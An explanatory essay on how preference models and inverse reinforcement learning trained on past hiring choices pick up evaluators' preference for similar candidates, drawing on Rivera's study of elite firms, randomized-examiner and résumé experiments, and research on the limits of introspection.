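# How systems that learn from human choices absorb evaluators' unstated preference for people like themselves

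## Background: similarity, choices and learned values

Developers often build software that screens job applicants by fitting a model to the files of past candidates so that it predicts whom the interviewers chose. Suppose a consulting firm does this with ten years of its own interviewers' decisions. The model predicts well, and the firm starts using it on new applications. An analyst then examines the model and finds that, among candidates with equal test results, it favours those who rowed or skied, who spent a year abroad before university, and who write about themselves in the brisk, easy tone of the firm's partners. None of these traits is on the score sheet. Most of the interviewers rowed or skied themselves, but they thought they were choosing good consultants and would be unhappy to see the list.

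The firm is invented, but its interviewers behave much like real ones. In *Hiring as Cultural Matching* (2012), Rivera found that employers at elite firms sought candidates who resembled them in leisure pursuits, experiences and manner. In *The Inversion Problem* (2023), Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues include résumé screening and college admissions among the tasks where a developer hopes to capture an expert's considered judgement but trains on the expert's behaviour. Past choices, they write, may include "subconscious bias that our deliberate selves wish wasn't there". The model in the example is not at fault as a predictor, because the interviewers did favour people like themselves and a model that ignored this would have predicted their choices less well. But the firm wanted the interviewers' judgement of merit, and its records mix that judgement with their liking for similar people.

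### Homophily

Sociologists call the tendency to favour or associate with people similar to oneself *homophily*. Paul Lazarsfeld and Robert Merton coined the word in a 1954 essay on friendship in two American housing projects, one all white and the other, in Pittsburgh, split about evenly between black and white residents. The Pittsburgh residents named their three closest friends and gave their opinions on racially mixed housing, and Lazarsfeld and Merton compared the answers. According to *Homophily* (Kurgan, Brawley and colleagues, 2019), 34% of the white residents both supported mixed housing and thought it worked, but 45% of their friendships were with one another.

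This evidence was thin given how heavily later research relied on it. Lazarsfeld and Merton left out the black residents, about half of those surveyed, because nearly all of them favoured mixed housing and so offered too little contrast. In *Living In/difference, or How to Imagine Ambi-valent Networks*, Albrecht, Chun and Kurgan (2021) draw attention to a footnote in which the two sociologists call homophily a descriptive concept, not an interpretative one. Finding homophily among friends shows that they are alike, but not why. They may have sought each other out, lived on the same staircase, or had nobody else to meet.

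In hiring, too, similarity can arise without preference. If eight applicants in ten went to the interviewer's kind of school, then about eight hires in ten will have gone there too, even if the interviewer chooses at random. McPherson, Smith-Lovin and Cook (2001) call this baseline homophily in *Birds of a Feather*, the standard review of the subject. They call similarity beyond what the pool of available people would produce by chance inbreeding homophily. It can come from personal taste, but also from clubs and workplaces that bring similar people together, and a shared trait may go along with another trait that drives the choice. A firm full of rowers therefore proves little about its interviewers' preferences unless we know who else they could have hired.

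### How choices become scores

A learning system, too, needs records of choices between known alternatives. It describes each option by *features*, which for a job candidate might be a test mark, years of experience, and a 1 or 0 for whether the candidate rowed. A *reward function* is a rule that turns these features into a single number for how much the option is valued. The simplest version is a weighted sum. If each mark on the test is worth half a point and rowing is worth one point, a rower who scored 7 gets 4.5 and a non-rower who scored 8 gets 4.0.

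People do not choose with perfect consistency, so the learner also needs a rule that turns scores into probabilities. The usual one is the logistic rule. Where r(x) and r(y) are the scores of two options, the probability of choosing x over y is

P(x over y) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(x) − r(y))))

Two options with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being chosen. The higher-scoring option's chance rises to 73% with a gap of 1, 88% with a gap of 2 and 95% with a gap of 3. The rower in the example, half a point ahead, is chosen about 62% of the time despite the lower test mark. The gap is also the *log-odds* of the choice, which is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the probability of choosing x to the probability of choosing y. Log-odds of 1 mean odds of about 2.7 to 1.

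*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) derives the formula from one assumption, that people pick each option with a probability proportional to the exponential of its score. For two options, the probability of picking x is exp(r(x)) / (exp(r(x)) + exp(r(y))), and dividing top and bottom by exp(r(x)) gives the logistic rule. Statisticians call this the Bradley–Terry model, after a 1952 paper, while economists call it the logit model and associate it with Daniel McFadden's work in the 1970s.

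Economists and some machine learning researchers interpret the randomness in models of human choice differently. In the economists' version, as Rawat and Rust (2026) explain in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a person picks whatever she values most, and her choices look random because she saw things that the observer did not. Some work in machine learning treats the same randomness as error on her part. The difference matters for an interviewer's records. What looks like noise around her judgement of merit may be a consistent response to something absent from the file, such as whether the candidate's past resembled her own. *Hidden context* is whatever affects the choices but is missing from the data given to the learner.

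To fit the weights, the learner searches for the values that make the recorded choices most probable. When the score is a weighted sum of features, this amounts to logistic regression on feature differences, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) explain in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. For each pair, the learner subtracts the rejected candidate's features from those of the chosen one, then finds the weights that best account for the choices. Because only differences in score enter the calculation, adding ten points to every candidate changes nothing. An interviewer's generosity therefore doesn't affect the weights if she extends it equally to every candidate, but it can if she favours people like herself, because it then raises one candidate's score relative to the other's.

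### Inverse reinforcement learning and preference models

Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error to earn a reward that somebody has specified. *Inverse reinforcement learning* instead infers a reward function that would explain observed behaviour. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced the problem in 2000, in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, partly as a way for machines to learn skills by watching experts. The method suits tasks whose goals people can pursue more easily than they can write down.

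The behaviour is usually a sequence, in which each choice alters the ones that follow. A recruiter with five interview slots who gives one away has four left, and the value of giving it away depends partly on how she can use the other four. The learner therefore applies the logistic rule to the sum of the immediate reward and expected later rewards, which count for somewhat less, and looks for the reward function that makes the whole sequence likely. The largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of is in Google Maps. Its developers used 110 million trips to estimate how travellers trade off traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery, without asking them, and the resulting recommendations improved a measure of route quality by 16 to 24%. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) gives an example closer to hiring, in which a labour economist watches workers choose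 between job offers and tries to infer what they care about.

A *preference model* learns from direct comparisons between pairs of options rather than from a sequence. It uses the logistic rule to fit a score to these comparisons and can then score options that nobody has compared. When developers use it to train another system, they call it a reward model. In the best-known case, chatbots, annotators pick the better of two answers, a reward model learns to score answers accordingly, and further training pushes the chatbot towards answers with high scores.

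In such systems, no one lists the features. The developer takes a language model that has already learned to represent text as a long row of numbers, and adds a final step that converts the row into one score. Liu and colleagues count 4,096 numbers in the row for LLaMA 7B, a fairly small language model, and none of them is labeled. If a firm built its screening model this way, nobody would decide whether rowing should matter. If some combination of the numbers tracked rowing and helped predict the interviewers' choices, the fitting would tend to give it weight.

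The two methods are closely related. *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that the choice rule in one common version of inverse reinforcement learning has exactly the same mathematical form as the Bradley–Terry model. The literature on chatbot training rarely mentions this connection, according to Lambert (2025) in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. For a single choice without later consequences, the two methods are equivalent. Choosing between two finalists is close to that case, and the consulting firm's screening model is in effect a preference model over candidates.

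Lambert also warns that the word "value" can cause confusion. In reinforcement learning it means a numerical estimate of future reward, while in ethics it means a principle. A positive weight on rowing is a value in the numerical sense, and it may or may not reflect a principle that the interviewers hold. "Criterion", the more natural word in hiring, is just as ambiguous.

### Four meanings of "criterion"

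Kleinberg and colleagues give an example from baseball. The rulebook defines the strike zone, the area through which a pitch must pass to count as a strike, as a rectangle. The zone umpires actually call is an irregular oval, shorter and wider than the rectangle. A robot umpire trained on their calls would learn the oval. The criterion for a strike therefore depends on whether one means the written rule or the umpires' practice.

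Hiring needs a finer division, because interviewers also give reasons for their choices and can later reconsider them. Stated criteria are either the organisation's *official policy*, set out for example in a score sheet, or the evaluator's *stated reason* for a particular choice. An *operative criterion* is a property of the candidate that, if it alone were changed, would change at least some of the evaluator's choices, whether or not anyone mentions it. An *endorsed criterion* is an operative criterion that the evaluator accepts as a proper reason after learning that it shaped the choices.

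All four can differ in a single decision. Suppose Ruth Hallam, a partner at the consulting firm, has to choose between two finalists, Owen and Samir. The criteria on her score sheet are the mark on a case exercise and the clarity of a written summary, and the two men have tied on both. She picks Owen and writes in her notes that he was more confident under pressure.

Suppose someone could rerun the afternoon with small changes. Hallam would still have picked Owen if he had been nervous. Both of them rowed at university, and she would have picked Samir if Owen had fenced instead. She would also have picked Samir if Owen had not asked, near the end, what the client in the exercise had already tried. When shown all this, Hallam is embarrassed about the rowing and says it should not have counted. She thinks the question should count, because a good consultant asks it, and that the score sheet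 ought to give credit for it.

The official policy is the two marks, and the stated reason is confidence. The operative criteria are rowing and the question about the client, but Hallam endorses only the question. Rowing looks like a *disavowed criterion*, one that the evaluator rejects on learning of it, though deciding what should count as disavowal requires more than noting a moment's embarrassment.

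The firm's records contain only the two candidates' files and the fact that Owen won. Because the candidates' marks are equal, the pair provides no evidence for giving marks any weight. Owen's rowing is on his CV, but his question to Hallam is in neither file. A model can therefore learn to favour rowing from this decision, but it can learn nothing about the question, which is the only reason for the choice that Hallam would defend.

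### A pool of evaluators

Hallam is one evaluator, and a firm's records mix the choices of many. The simplest case that shows what mixing does has two backgrounds, A and B, which might be regions or types of school. Of the evaluators, 80% come from A and 20% from B. Evaluator i gives candidate x the score

r_i(x) = q(x) + m_i(x)

where q(x) is the candidate's ability, which every evaluator judges alike, and m_i(x) is 1 if the candidate shares the evaluator's background and 0 otherwise. The second part is the *match term*: it depends on the similarity between evaluator and candidate, not on the candidate alone. Real interviewers would differ in how strongly they favour their own, and few of them would sort neatly into two groups, but the arithmetic stays easier to follow if every bonus is the same.

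Suppose two equally able candidates apply, one from each background. Their abilities cancel in the difference, which leaves only the match term. An evaluator from A prefers the candidate from A with log-odds of 1, or about 73% of the time, while an evaluator from B prefers that same candidate about 27% of the time. All the evaluators favor candidates from their own background to the same degree, and none of them believes that people from A are better than people from B.

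The firm records which candidate won each comparison but not who the evaluator was, and the candidates' files make their backgrounds easy to tell. A preference model fitted to these records has to give each candidate one score, regardless of who is judging. Language models learn from human feedback in much the same way. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) describes annotators who each have an implicit reward function, and a training procedure that fits a single function to their pooled choices. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), the result depends on whose comparisons were pooled and how the fitting combines them, so it should not be mistaken for a neutral "human preference". In the hiring example, every evaluator gives a bonus to "someone like me", but the formula cannot represent this because it has no term for the evaluator. The model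 will still give two equally able people scores that differ by some amount, possibly zero, and only the 80/20 split distinguishes A from B.

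## How evaluators come to choose people like themselves

The two-background example included an assumed match term, the same bonus from every evaluator for a shared background, without explaining why evaluators would add it. Rivera's study of elite American law firms, investment banks and consulting firms is the most detailed account of how real evaluators come to do so. She had planned to study gender in hiring, but turned to similarity after noticing how often employers used it to judge applicants.

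### Inside the recruiting season

Between 2006 and 2008 Rivera interviewed 120 people involved in hiring, 40 from each industry, ranging from managing directors and hiring partners to mid-level staff and human resources managers. She asked what they looked for and what they had thought of recent candidates. Those who screened résumés also judged a set of invented ones aloud. All the invented candidates had gone to selective universities and met the firms' minimum grades, but they differed in sex, ethnicity, prestige of university, grades, previous employer and pastimes. Because several of these varied at once, an evaluator's preference couldn't be traced to any single difference. Rivera used the résumés to get people talking and did not treat them as an experiment.

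She also spent nine months in 2006 and 2007 as an unpaid intern in the recruiting department of one firm, which she calls Holt Halliday. She helped at recruitment events, questioned interviewers after they had seen candidates, and sat in on the meetings where they decided whom to hire. She could not sit in on the interviews because of the firm's wishes and her ethics board's rules, so she knows what happened in them only from what interviewers told her or one another.

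These firms recruited mainly on the campuses of prestigious universities. After screening résumés, they had one or two employees interview each applicant for 20 to 45 minutes. Applicants who did well went on to three to six more interviews, held back to back. The interviewers were working lawyers, bankers and consultants with little training in interviewing, and they might soon share an office with the people they picked. Rivera chose such firms partly because the effect of similarity should be easiest to see where applicants' qualifications differ least. She accepts that this choice may magnify the importance of similarity compared with other workplaces.

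### Fit as official policy

The firms instructed evaluators to assess "cultural fit" alongside technical and communication skills. In practice, according to Rivera, fit meant perceived similarity to the firm's existing employees, mostly in leisure pursuits but also in background and manner. Evaluators distinguished it from the ability to handle clients, which they called polish and thought a firm could teach. Management researchers usually use the term "fit" differently, to mean agreement between a person and an organisation about how to work, for example alone or in teams. Research has linked that kind of match to job satisfaction and staying longer in a job.

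Evaluators wanted colleagues like themselves partly because they worked nights and weekends, often away from home, and their colleagues became most of their social life. Many also thought the work needed little specialised skill, so once a candidate had passed the first screen, further differences in grades mattered less than whether the candidate would be pleasant company. Firms favoured similarity because most new hires left within four years, and managers hoped that people who liked their colleagues would stay longer. Even evaluators who disapproved of judging candidates by similarity, such as a consultant Rivera calls Priya, did so because their firms wanted it.

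When screening résumés, evaluators tended to compare applicants with their image of the firm. They described some firms as sporty or "fratty", others as intellectual, "white-shoe" or scrappy. At Holt, a candidate spoke well and solved the business problem, but a manager argued against him because his taste for eighteenth-century literature and avant-garde film made him seem too intellectual for the firm, and he was not called back. An attorney at another firm usually passed over people with strong outside interests because he and his colleagues had few outside interests themselves.

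In interviews, evaluators more often compared the candidate with themselves. An attorney called Carlos told Rivera that he used himself as the measure because he had nothing else to go on. The reasoning was that an evaluator represents the firm, so whoever fits the evaluator will fit everyone else. Roughly four-fifths of the evaluators used what they called the airplane test, asking themselves whether they would enjoy being stranded at an airport with the candidate. Human resources departments often endorsed this test.

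The two comparisons affect a model differently. Similarity to the firm's image raises a candidate's rating by the same amount whichever employee is judging, while the effect of similarity to the evaluator changes with the interviewer, which makes it a match term in the strict sense. Under the firms' policy, evaluators were supposed to judge candidates' similarity to the firm's image, but in interviews they estimated it from candidates' similarity to themselves.

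### One's own career as the model of merit

Similarity also changed how able evaluators thought a candidate was, partly because they knew more about backgrounds like their own. A banker who had been at Yale knew that one applicant's degree there, in ethics, politics and economics, was among the university's hardest, while a colleague might have thought it was easy and discounted his grades. Consultants from the Ivy League, a group of prestigious universities in the north-eastern United States, found it hard to judge what good marks from elsewhere were worth. Familiarity could also hurt a candidate, because evaluators gave less credit for courses they knew were easy.

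But Rivera found that evaluators went beyond what they knew and tended to regard their own path as better. A consultant who had been a college athlete put the two athletes among the invented candidates at the top of his list. He declined to interview others who had higher grades from more prestigious schools and relevant work experience, explaining that he knew what competitive sport demands of a student but was unsure how impressive it was to edit a paper or run a club. Evaluators with high grades trusted grades more than did those with weaker records, such as the attorney Andrea. People trained in finance or engineering wanted candidates with the same training, and a consultant with an arts background counted a history degree in a candidate's favour. According to one consulting director, interviewers even preferred candidates who answered in their own style, whether that was quick calculation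 or intuition.

Earlier sociologists had described people as unconsciously drawn to others like themselves, but Rivera's evaluators often chose such people deliberately. They had no reliable way to predict who would do well, but they had done fairly well themselves, so they reasoned that candidates with similar experiences were likely to succeed. The inference is poor, since none of them had counted the people with the same past who failed or those with a different past who thrived, but it is still an inference about merit. In the earlier formula, r = q + m, ability and similarity were separate terms that an observer could in principle distinguish. These evaluators let similarity raise their estimate of ability, so even if asked to judge ability alone, they would have included similarity in their judgement.

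### Excitement and the need for a champion

Evaluators also enjoyed finding experiences they shared with a candidate. When a banker called Sandeep saw squash on an invented résumé, he smiled, said he loved anyone who played it, and ranked the candidate first. A consulting director with a public service background read the same résumé, decided she would have nothing to talk about with someone who had worked in commodity sales, and rejected the candidate.

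Such feelings affected the outcome. Interviewers treated an easy conversation about a shared hobby as evidence that the candidate would get on with clients. A few admitted to lowering the technical standard. A banking director called Max said that when he was getting on well with someone, he left out the numerical questions because he didn't want to see the candidate flounder. An omission like this would be hard to detect in a firm's files, which would contain only a favourable report on the candidate.

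The effect was strongest in the meetings where evaluators compared candidates. There were so many candidates that each needed a champion, an interviewer excited enough to argue for an offer. Vishal, a soft-spoken banker who felt out of place in his firm, had fought for a candidate only once. That candidate was shy and driven, while Vishal's colleagues were looking for someone more like a confident private-school boy. The candidate got the offer. This case is useful evidence because if evaluators had merely shared a liking for sport and self-assurance, Vishal would have had no reason to champion this man.

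Rivera counted how many of her 120 interviewees spontaneously used similarity in each of three ways while judging a candidate. She counted 117 who selected on fit as their firms required, and in the text she adds only that this was the most common of the three. The labels on her chart, read from left to right, give 94 for using one's own experience to understand and value qualifications and 107 for excitement. Doing something once was enough to be counted, so these figures measure how widespread each habit was among evaluators, not how many decisions it changed.

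### Structured questions and the weight of fit

Rivera also asked evaluators to list the criteria they used in interviews and rank them. The share who put fit first varied by industry.

| Industry | What the interview contained | Ranked fit first |
|---|---|---|
| Law firms | Informal conversation | 30 of 40 (75%) |
| Investment banks | Conversation and basic questions about finance | 26 of 40 (65%) |
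| Consulting firms | Conversation and a business case of 20 to 30 minutes | 16 of 40 (40%) |

Fit mattered least in consulting, where new hires had the most teamwork and client contact, and most in law, where they had the least. Rivera explains this by pointing to the case interview, which gave consultants something else to judge. Candidates who failed the case badly were rejected, however likeable they were. Among those who did better, fit still mattered a good deal. One manager passed a candidate with a mediocre case to the next round after writing on the form that the candidate would soon be everyone's best friend.

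This reading is plausible and agrees with other research on structured interviews, but the comparison does not test causation. Consulting differs from law in the work it offers and the people it attracts, and firms that already cared less about fit may have been more willing to adopt case interviews. The ranking is also hard to interpret because consultants had an extra criterion they could rank first. Fit could drop to second and still decide between two candidates who had both solved the case. To isolate the effect of the format, a firm would have to assign interview formats at random and compare whom its evaluators chose.

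### Sex, race and performance

Rivera doubts that evaluators' preference for similar pastimes was a cover for preferring their own sex or race, though she does not deny that discrimination occurred. Most interviews paired a white evaluator with a white candidate or a man with a man, and evaluators still used cultural similarity to tell those candidates apart. At Holt, most interviewers were white or male, yet the firm hired women and ethnic minorities at higher rates than white and male applicants. Culture and demography were also only weakly linked in that pool. Among applicants from the professional school she followed, minority applicants were more likely than white ones to have attended an Ivy League college, and women were more likely than men to have been competitive athletes, so choosing athletes did not amount to excluding women. Where culture and demography are more closely linked,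 she expects choosing by cultural similarity to produce more bias by sex and race.

The firms also had other ways to choose. Applicants varied in class rank, relevant courses and test scores, and evaluators could have given these more weight. At Holt, the contents of a candidate's résumé predicted neither the interview ratings nor the offers.

Rivera did not measure how well the people hired later performed. Similar colleagues may trust one another and communicate easily, but they may also focus less on the task and make worse decisions. And someone picked for a deep commitment to sport may be ill suited to a job that takes up 65 hours a week or more. So we cannot tell from the study whether evaluators who weighed fit heavily were making a mistake by their firms' own standards.

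### What they said openly and what they left out

Much of this selection was deliberate and open. Firms made fit a formal criterion, evaluators defended it to a visiting sociologist, and a partner at Holt told recruits at a campus presentation that they would gain a lifelong network of close friends. This complicates any account that treats similarity as a hidden bias evaluators would be ashamed to discover, because an interviewer who liked a fellow rower could have justified the preference by pointing to fit on the score sheet.

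Evaluators talked about squash and marathons as signs of personality and seldom mentioned the class origin of these pastimes. Rivera points out that the activities they preferred belonged largely to the white upper middle class, and that evaluators wanted long and serious participation, sometimes asking questions to check that it was real. Reaching that level takes years of time and money from applicants and their parents. Less affluent students are more likely to believe that classroom achievement will count most, and they focus their effort there. An evaluator who asked only whether a candidate would be good company at an airport could therefore favour the children of richer families without thinking about income. Rivera adds that many of the activities were stereotypically masculine, which could count against both women and men with other interests.

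Official policy was to measure candidates against the firm, but several evaluators told Rivera in confidence that they really measured candidates against themselves. The head of recruiting at one bank said, "You are basically hiring yourself." In their written reports, however, interviewers recorded their impressions and left out the details behind them. A report might praise a candidate's presence without mentioning that he and the interviewer had both run the New York marathon. The records on which a firm might later train a model could therefore lack reasons that evaluators would readily explain in conversation.

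The word "fit" is vague enough to cover all of this. In *Guess Who Doesn't Fit In at Work* (2015), a newspaper article, Rivera argued that its meaning had shifted from a systematic analysis of who would thrive in a workplace to quick judgements about whom managers would like to spend time with. According to slides Rivera prepared for a talk with nearly the same title, 82% of managers worldwide call fit one of the most important qualities in a new hire, but only about half have a clear idea of their organisation's culture, and a third say their company has concrete tools for measuring fit. A manager without a clear idea of the culture has little to compare a candidate with except herself.

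### Examiners assigned by lottery

Interviews can show how evaluators reason, but not how often a different evaluator would have changed a candidate's result. Measuring that requires similar candidates to be assigned to different evaluators by chance, as happens in Spain's entry examinations for judges and prosecutors. In *Do recruiters prefer applicants with similar skills?*, Bagues and Perez-Villadoniga (2009) studied these examinations from 2003 to 2007, covering 21,405 candidates and 27 committees of nine members each. Officials listed the candidates alphabetically, drew a starting letter by lottery, and assigned candidates to committees in order from that letter. As expected with random assignment, the candidates' earlier marks, sex, experience and home region were unrelated to the kind of committee they got.

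All candidates first took the same multiple-choice test, mostly on civil and criminal law. About 9,300 of the candidates in the analysis passed it and took two oral examinations before a committee. The first again covered mainly civil and criminal law, while the second covered procedure and commercial, administrative and social law. Bagues and Perez-Villadoniga measured the share of each committee's professors, judges and court secretaries who specialised in civil or criminal law, which averaged 64%.

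Specialists marked more harshly in their own field. When a committee's expertise in the subjects of the first oral rose by one standard deviation (a measure of spread), marks in that exam fell by 0.25 points out of 25. Yet the candidates who passed both orals resembled the committee. For the same increase in expertise, their scores on the original multiple-choice test were 0.42 points higher, or about 5% of a standard deviation.

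Evaluators who set a higher standard in their own specialty can end up choosing people like themselves. Suppose a committee of criminal lawyers requires at least 15 marks in criminal law and 13 in procedure, while a committee of procedural lawyers requires 13 in criminal law and 15 in procedure. Ana scores 16 in criminal law and 13 in procedure, and Luis scores 13 and 16. The criminal lawyers pass Ana and fail Luis, and the procedural lawyers do the opposite. Each committee ends up with a recruit like its members, although neither showed favouritism.

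The effect is small, and parts of it are not robust. The fall of 0.7 percentage points in the pass rate at the first oral could have been chance, and a committee's expertise made no difference to how many people it eventually hired. When Bagues and Perez-Villadoniga took account of the members' age, sex and experience, the estimated resemblance stayed the same size but was no longer statistically significant. In the version published in 2012, they conclude more firmly that applicants strong in the recruiters' own skills were significantly more likely to be hired. In the earlier version, they could not tell whether specialists judged their own subject more accurately or simply cared about it more, either of which would explain the pattern. The resemblance here is also in legal knowledge, which is much more closely related to merit than playing squash is.

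Evaluators who prefer people like themselves in one respect evidently cannot be assumed to do so in another. For sex, studies with randomly assigned evaluators have found results that run against homophily. Bagues and Perez-Villadoniga cite research on the same Spanish examinations in which candidates were less likely to succeed before a committee with a majority of their own sex. Bagues, Sylos-Labini and Zinovyeva (2015) examined 100,000 applications for professorships in Italy and Spain, judged by 8,000 randomly selected evaluators. Putting more women on a committee did not increase the number or the quality of the women who qualified. In 300,000 individual votes, men appeared to become less favourable to female candidates once a woman joined the committee. For race, evidence from American basketball is consistent with homophily. Players received up to 4% fewer fouls in matches where their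 race was similar to the referees', according to research described by EHL Insights, a publication of a Swiss hospitality school.

### Class signals in applications

Rivera and Tilcsik (2016), in *Class Advantage, Commitment Penalty*, tested whether signs of an upper-class upbringing help applicants get interviews. They sent one application for a summer job to each of 316 law offices, using invented students whose résumés suggested a higher or lower class background. According to ABA Journal's *Like polo and sailing?*, the higher-class students sailed, liked polo and classical music, and had mentored first-year law students. The lower-class students ran track, played casual soccer, liked country music, and had mentored first-generation college students.

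Of the 22 invitations the offices issued, 13 went to higher-class men, one to a lower-class man, three to higher-class women and five to lower-class women. If the four kinds of application went out in about equal numbers, roughly 16% of the higher-class men and about 1% of the lower-class men got an invitation. That is a very large difference, even with so few invitations. The difference among the women is too small to mean anything by itself.

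To find out why the women did not benefit, Rivera and Tilcsik surveyed 210 practising lawyers and interviewed 20 who did the hiring at large firms, as Contexts' *Class and Gender in Hiring for Elite Jobs* describes. Lawyers thought higher-class applicants suited the firms' culture and clients better, but suspected the women among them of being less committed to a demanding career. In interview passages quoted in Lawyers, Guns & Money's *Scenes from the classroom struggle* (2016), some imagined that a higher-class woman was looking for a husband, while a lower-class woman would work hard because she had debts to pay. When the researchers told them the result of the experiment, they most often brought up a bias against higher-class women, which many had seen in their own firms. Hiring attorneys could therefore name the criterion, although job advertisements did not state it.

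Outside elite firms the effects are weaker. For *The Labor Market Value of Taste*, Thomas (2018) answered 1,048 advertisements for ordinary office, sales and customer service jobs in four American cities. Each employer received two similar résumés a day apart. One mentioned classical music, tennis, jazz festivals and gourmet cooking, and the other mentioned country music, bowling, bluegrass and barbecuing. Among women applying for customer-facing jobs, 16.36% of those with highbrow tastes got a positive reply, against 13.27% of those with lowbrow tastes. This difference is not statistically significant at the 5% level, although the difference in formal interview requests alone is. Thomas found no reliable effect for men, or for women applying for jobs that weren't customer-facing.

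Neither experiment recorded the tastes or origins of the employers who replied. A liking for polo players could come from lawyers who grew up around polo or from lawyers who merely thought that clients would approve, and only the first is homophily. Thomas came closer to separating these in a second experiment, in which 1,428 hiring managers rated two such résumés for a job at a hotel and then reported their own tastes. On average they considered the highbrow applicant slightly more polished and competent but less warm. How much less depended on the manager. If t is a manager's liking for bowling, bluegrass and barbecue, from 1 for dislike to 3 for like, Thomas's estimates give

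warmth of highbrow applicant − warmth of lowbrow applicant = 0.22 − 0.12t

on a five-point scale. For a manager who disliked all three pastimes, the highbrow applicant came out 0.10 points warmer. For one who liked them all, the lowbrow applicant did, by 0.14 points. This is a match term measured directly, and it is tiny. It is also lopsided, because managers' liking for tennis and classical music made no detectable difference. Most of these managers had some fondness for the lowbrow pastimes, so matching worked against the higher-class applicant, whose apparent polish more than made up for it. The managers also said they would rather interview highbrow men as well as highbrow women, which employers in the field experiment had not done. They were different people answering a different question, but the contrast is a warning against taking evaluators' accounts of their preferences as a record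 of their choices.

Some attempts to find a similarity effect have failed. EHL Insights reports a study of recruiters that could not demonstrate one based on personality. *The Irony of Choice in Recruitment* describes three experiments in which master's students with human resources experience screened résumés, and similarity did not always make a candidate seem better suited to the job. When the job was unattractive, demographic similarity made the students see the applicant as less like themselves. How similar an evaluator feels to a candidate can therefore differ from how similar the two look on paper. Rivera's interviewers were responding to the similarity they felt, which a comparison of two people's files may miss.

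## When an evaluator would disavow a criterion

Hallam was embarrassed to learn that rowing had decided her choice between Owen and Samir. Her embarrassment is some evidence that she disavows the criterion, but people are also embarrassed when caught doing something they intend to keep doing. A week later, she might defend the preference by saying that rowers work well in teams, or she might still call it wrong but keep choosing rowers.

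There are four tests an observer could apply:

- what she says unprompted, before anyone has mentioned rowing
- her verdict when someone shows her that rowing changed her choices
- whether her behaviour changes once she knows
- what she would accept after full reflection, with the relevant facts, enough time and nobody to impress

The evaluator's verdict comes closest to the definition of disavowal, but it can be hasty, insincere or badly informed, so the other three tests serve as checks on it. Their results often conflict with her verdict and with one another.

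### Reasons given unprompted

In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), Nisbett and Wilson argued that people have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their judgements. In one experiment, 52 passers-by in a shop were asked which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, perhaps because shoppers like to see everything before they choose. Nobody gave position as a reason, and when the interviewer asked about it directly, virtually everyone denied that it had mattered.

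Nisbett and Wilson propose that people asked for their reasons work out what would plausibly cause a choice like theirs and report that. Their best evidence comes from an experiment about a job applicant, which Nisbett ran with Nancy Bellows. Women read a long file on an applicant for a counselling post at a crisis centre. The experimenters varied five things: whether the file described her as attractive, as academically outstanding, as having spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk, and as having been in a serious car accident, and whether the reader expected to meet her. The readers rated the applicant on four qualities, then estimated how much each of the five had affected each rating. A second group guessed what the effects would be without seeing the file.

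| Quality rated | Correlation of readers' reports with actual effects | Correlation of readers' reports with the second group's guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Sympathy towards clients | 0.14 | 0.84 |
| Flexibility | 0.11 | 0.77 |
| Likeability | −0.31 | 0.89 |

A correlation of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none. Readers very accurately described what influenced their intelligence ratings, but so did people who had read nothing, because everyone has a fair idea of what should count as a sign of intelligence. On the other three qualities, the readers were no more accurate than the people who guessed, and both groups were wrong. Similarly, when Hallam writes that Owen was confident under pressure, she may be giving a good reason to hire someone without having observed that it was her own reason.

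Each correlation rests on only five factors, so the low ones are very imprecise. The correlations also compare group averages, and each reader saw only one version of the file, so nobody can tell how much the coffee affected a particular reader, or whether the readers it affected most were the ones who noticed its effect. Nisbett and Wilson concede that they picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong, and that the shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish. A critic argued in *Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981) that their review of earlier research was selective and that subjects' guesses about what the experimenters expected could explain the new data.

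Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues found a way to test people's explanations for their choices without measuring what influenced those choices. In a 2005 experiment, they showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face was more attractive. The experimenter then handed over the chosen photograph and asked for reasons. In three of the fifteen trials, he used a card trick to hand over the rejected photograph instead. People noticed the switch at the time in only 13% of these trials. Including people who said afterwards that they had suspected something raised the figure to about a quarter. In the other trials, people explained a choice they had not made. One man said that he liked earrings, but the woman he had chosen was not wearing any. Johansson and Hall call this *choice blindness*.

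The effect extends to moral opinions, which people might be expected to know better than their taste in faces. In 2012 Hall, Johansson and Thomas Strandberg gave 160 people a paper survey on moral questions and secretly reversed some of their answers. When asked to discuss their answers, 69% missed at least one of two reversals, and many argued fluently for the opposite of what they had marked. But people introspect better with help. When Claire Petitmengin and colleagues repeated the photograph experiment in 2013, a trained interviewer guided some people through a careful description of how they had chosen, and those people detected the swap 80% of the time. Explaining a choice one never made is also an odd task, so doing it fluently does not prove that people are wrong about their real choices.

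We therefore can't infer much from Hallam's silence about rowing. She may not have known that it mattered, or may have known and thought it unfit to write down. Nisbett and Wilson's account also implies that people will name a criterion correctly when those around them consider it a sensible reason. That may be why Rivera's evaluators, whose firms had made fit official policy, were so open about using it. If a firm banned the word "fit", its evaluators might record the same preference in their interview notes as "presence".

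### Reasons made to suit the candidate

A preference may also produce the reasons people give for it. In *Constructed Criteria* (2005), Eric Uhlmann and Geoffrey Cohen asked people to assess a man and a woman for stereotypically male or female jobs. For the post of police chief, one candidate was streetwise and the other well educated. Evaluators rated whichever strengths the man had as more important for the job, though they did not describe him as tougher or cleverer than a woman with the same file. The bias disappeared when evaluators had to commit to criteria before they learned which candidate was the man.

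If interviewers choose their criteria to fit a candidate they already favor, asking them to endorse those criteria is nearly useless. Hallam could sincerely say that confidence matters, even if Owen's confidence was the reason Hallam came to think so.

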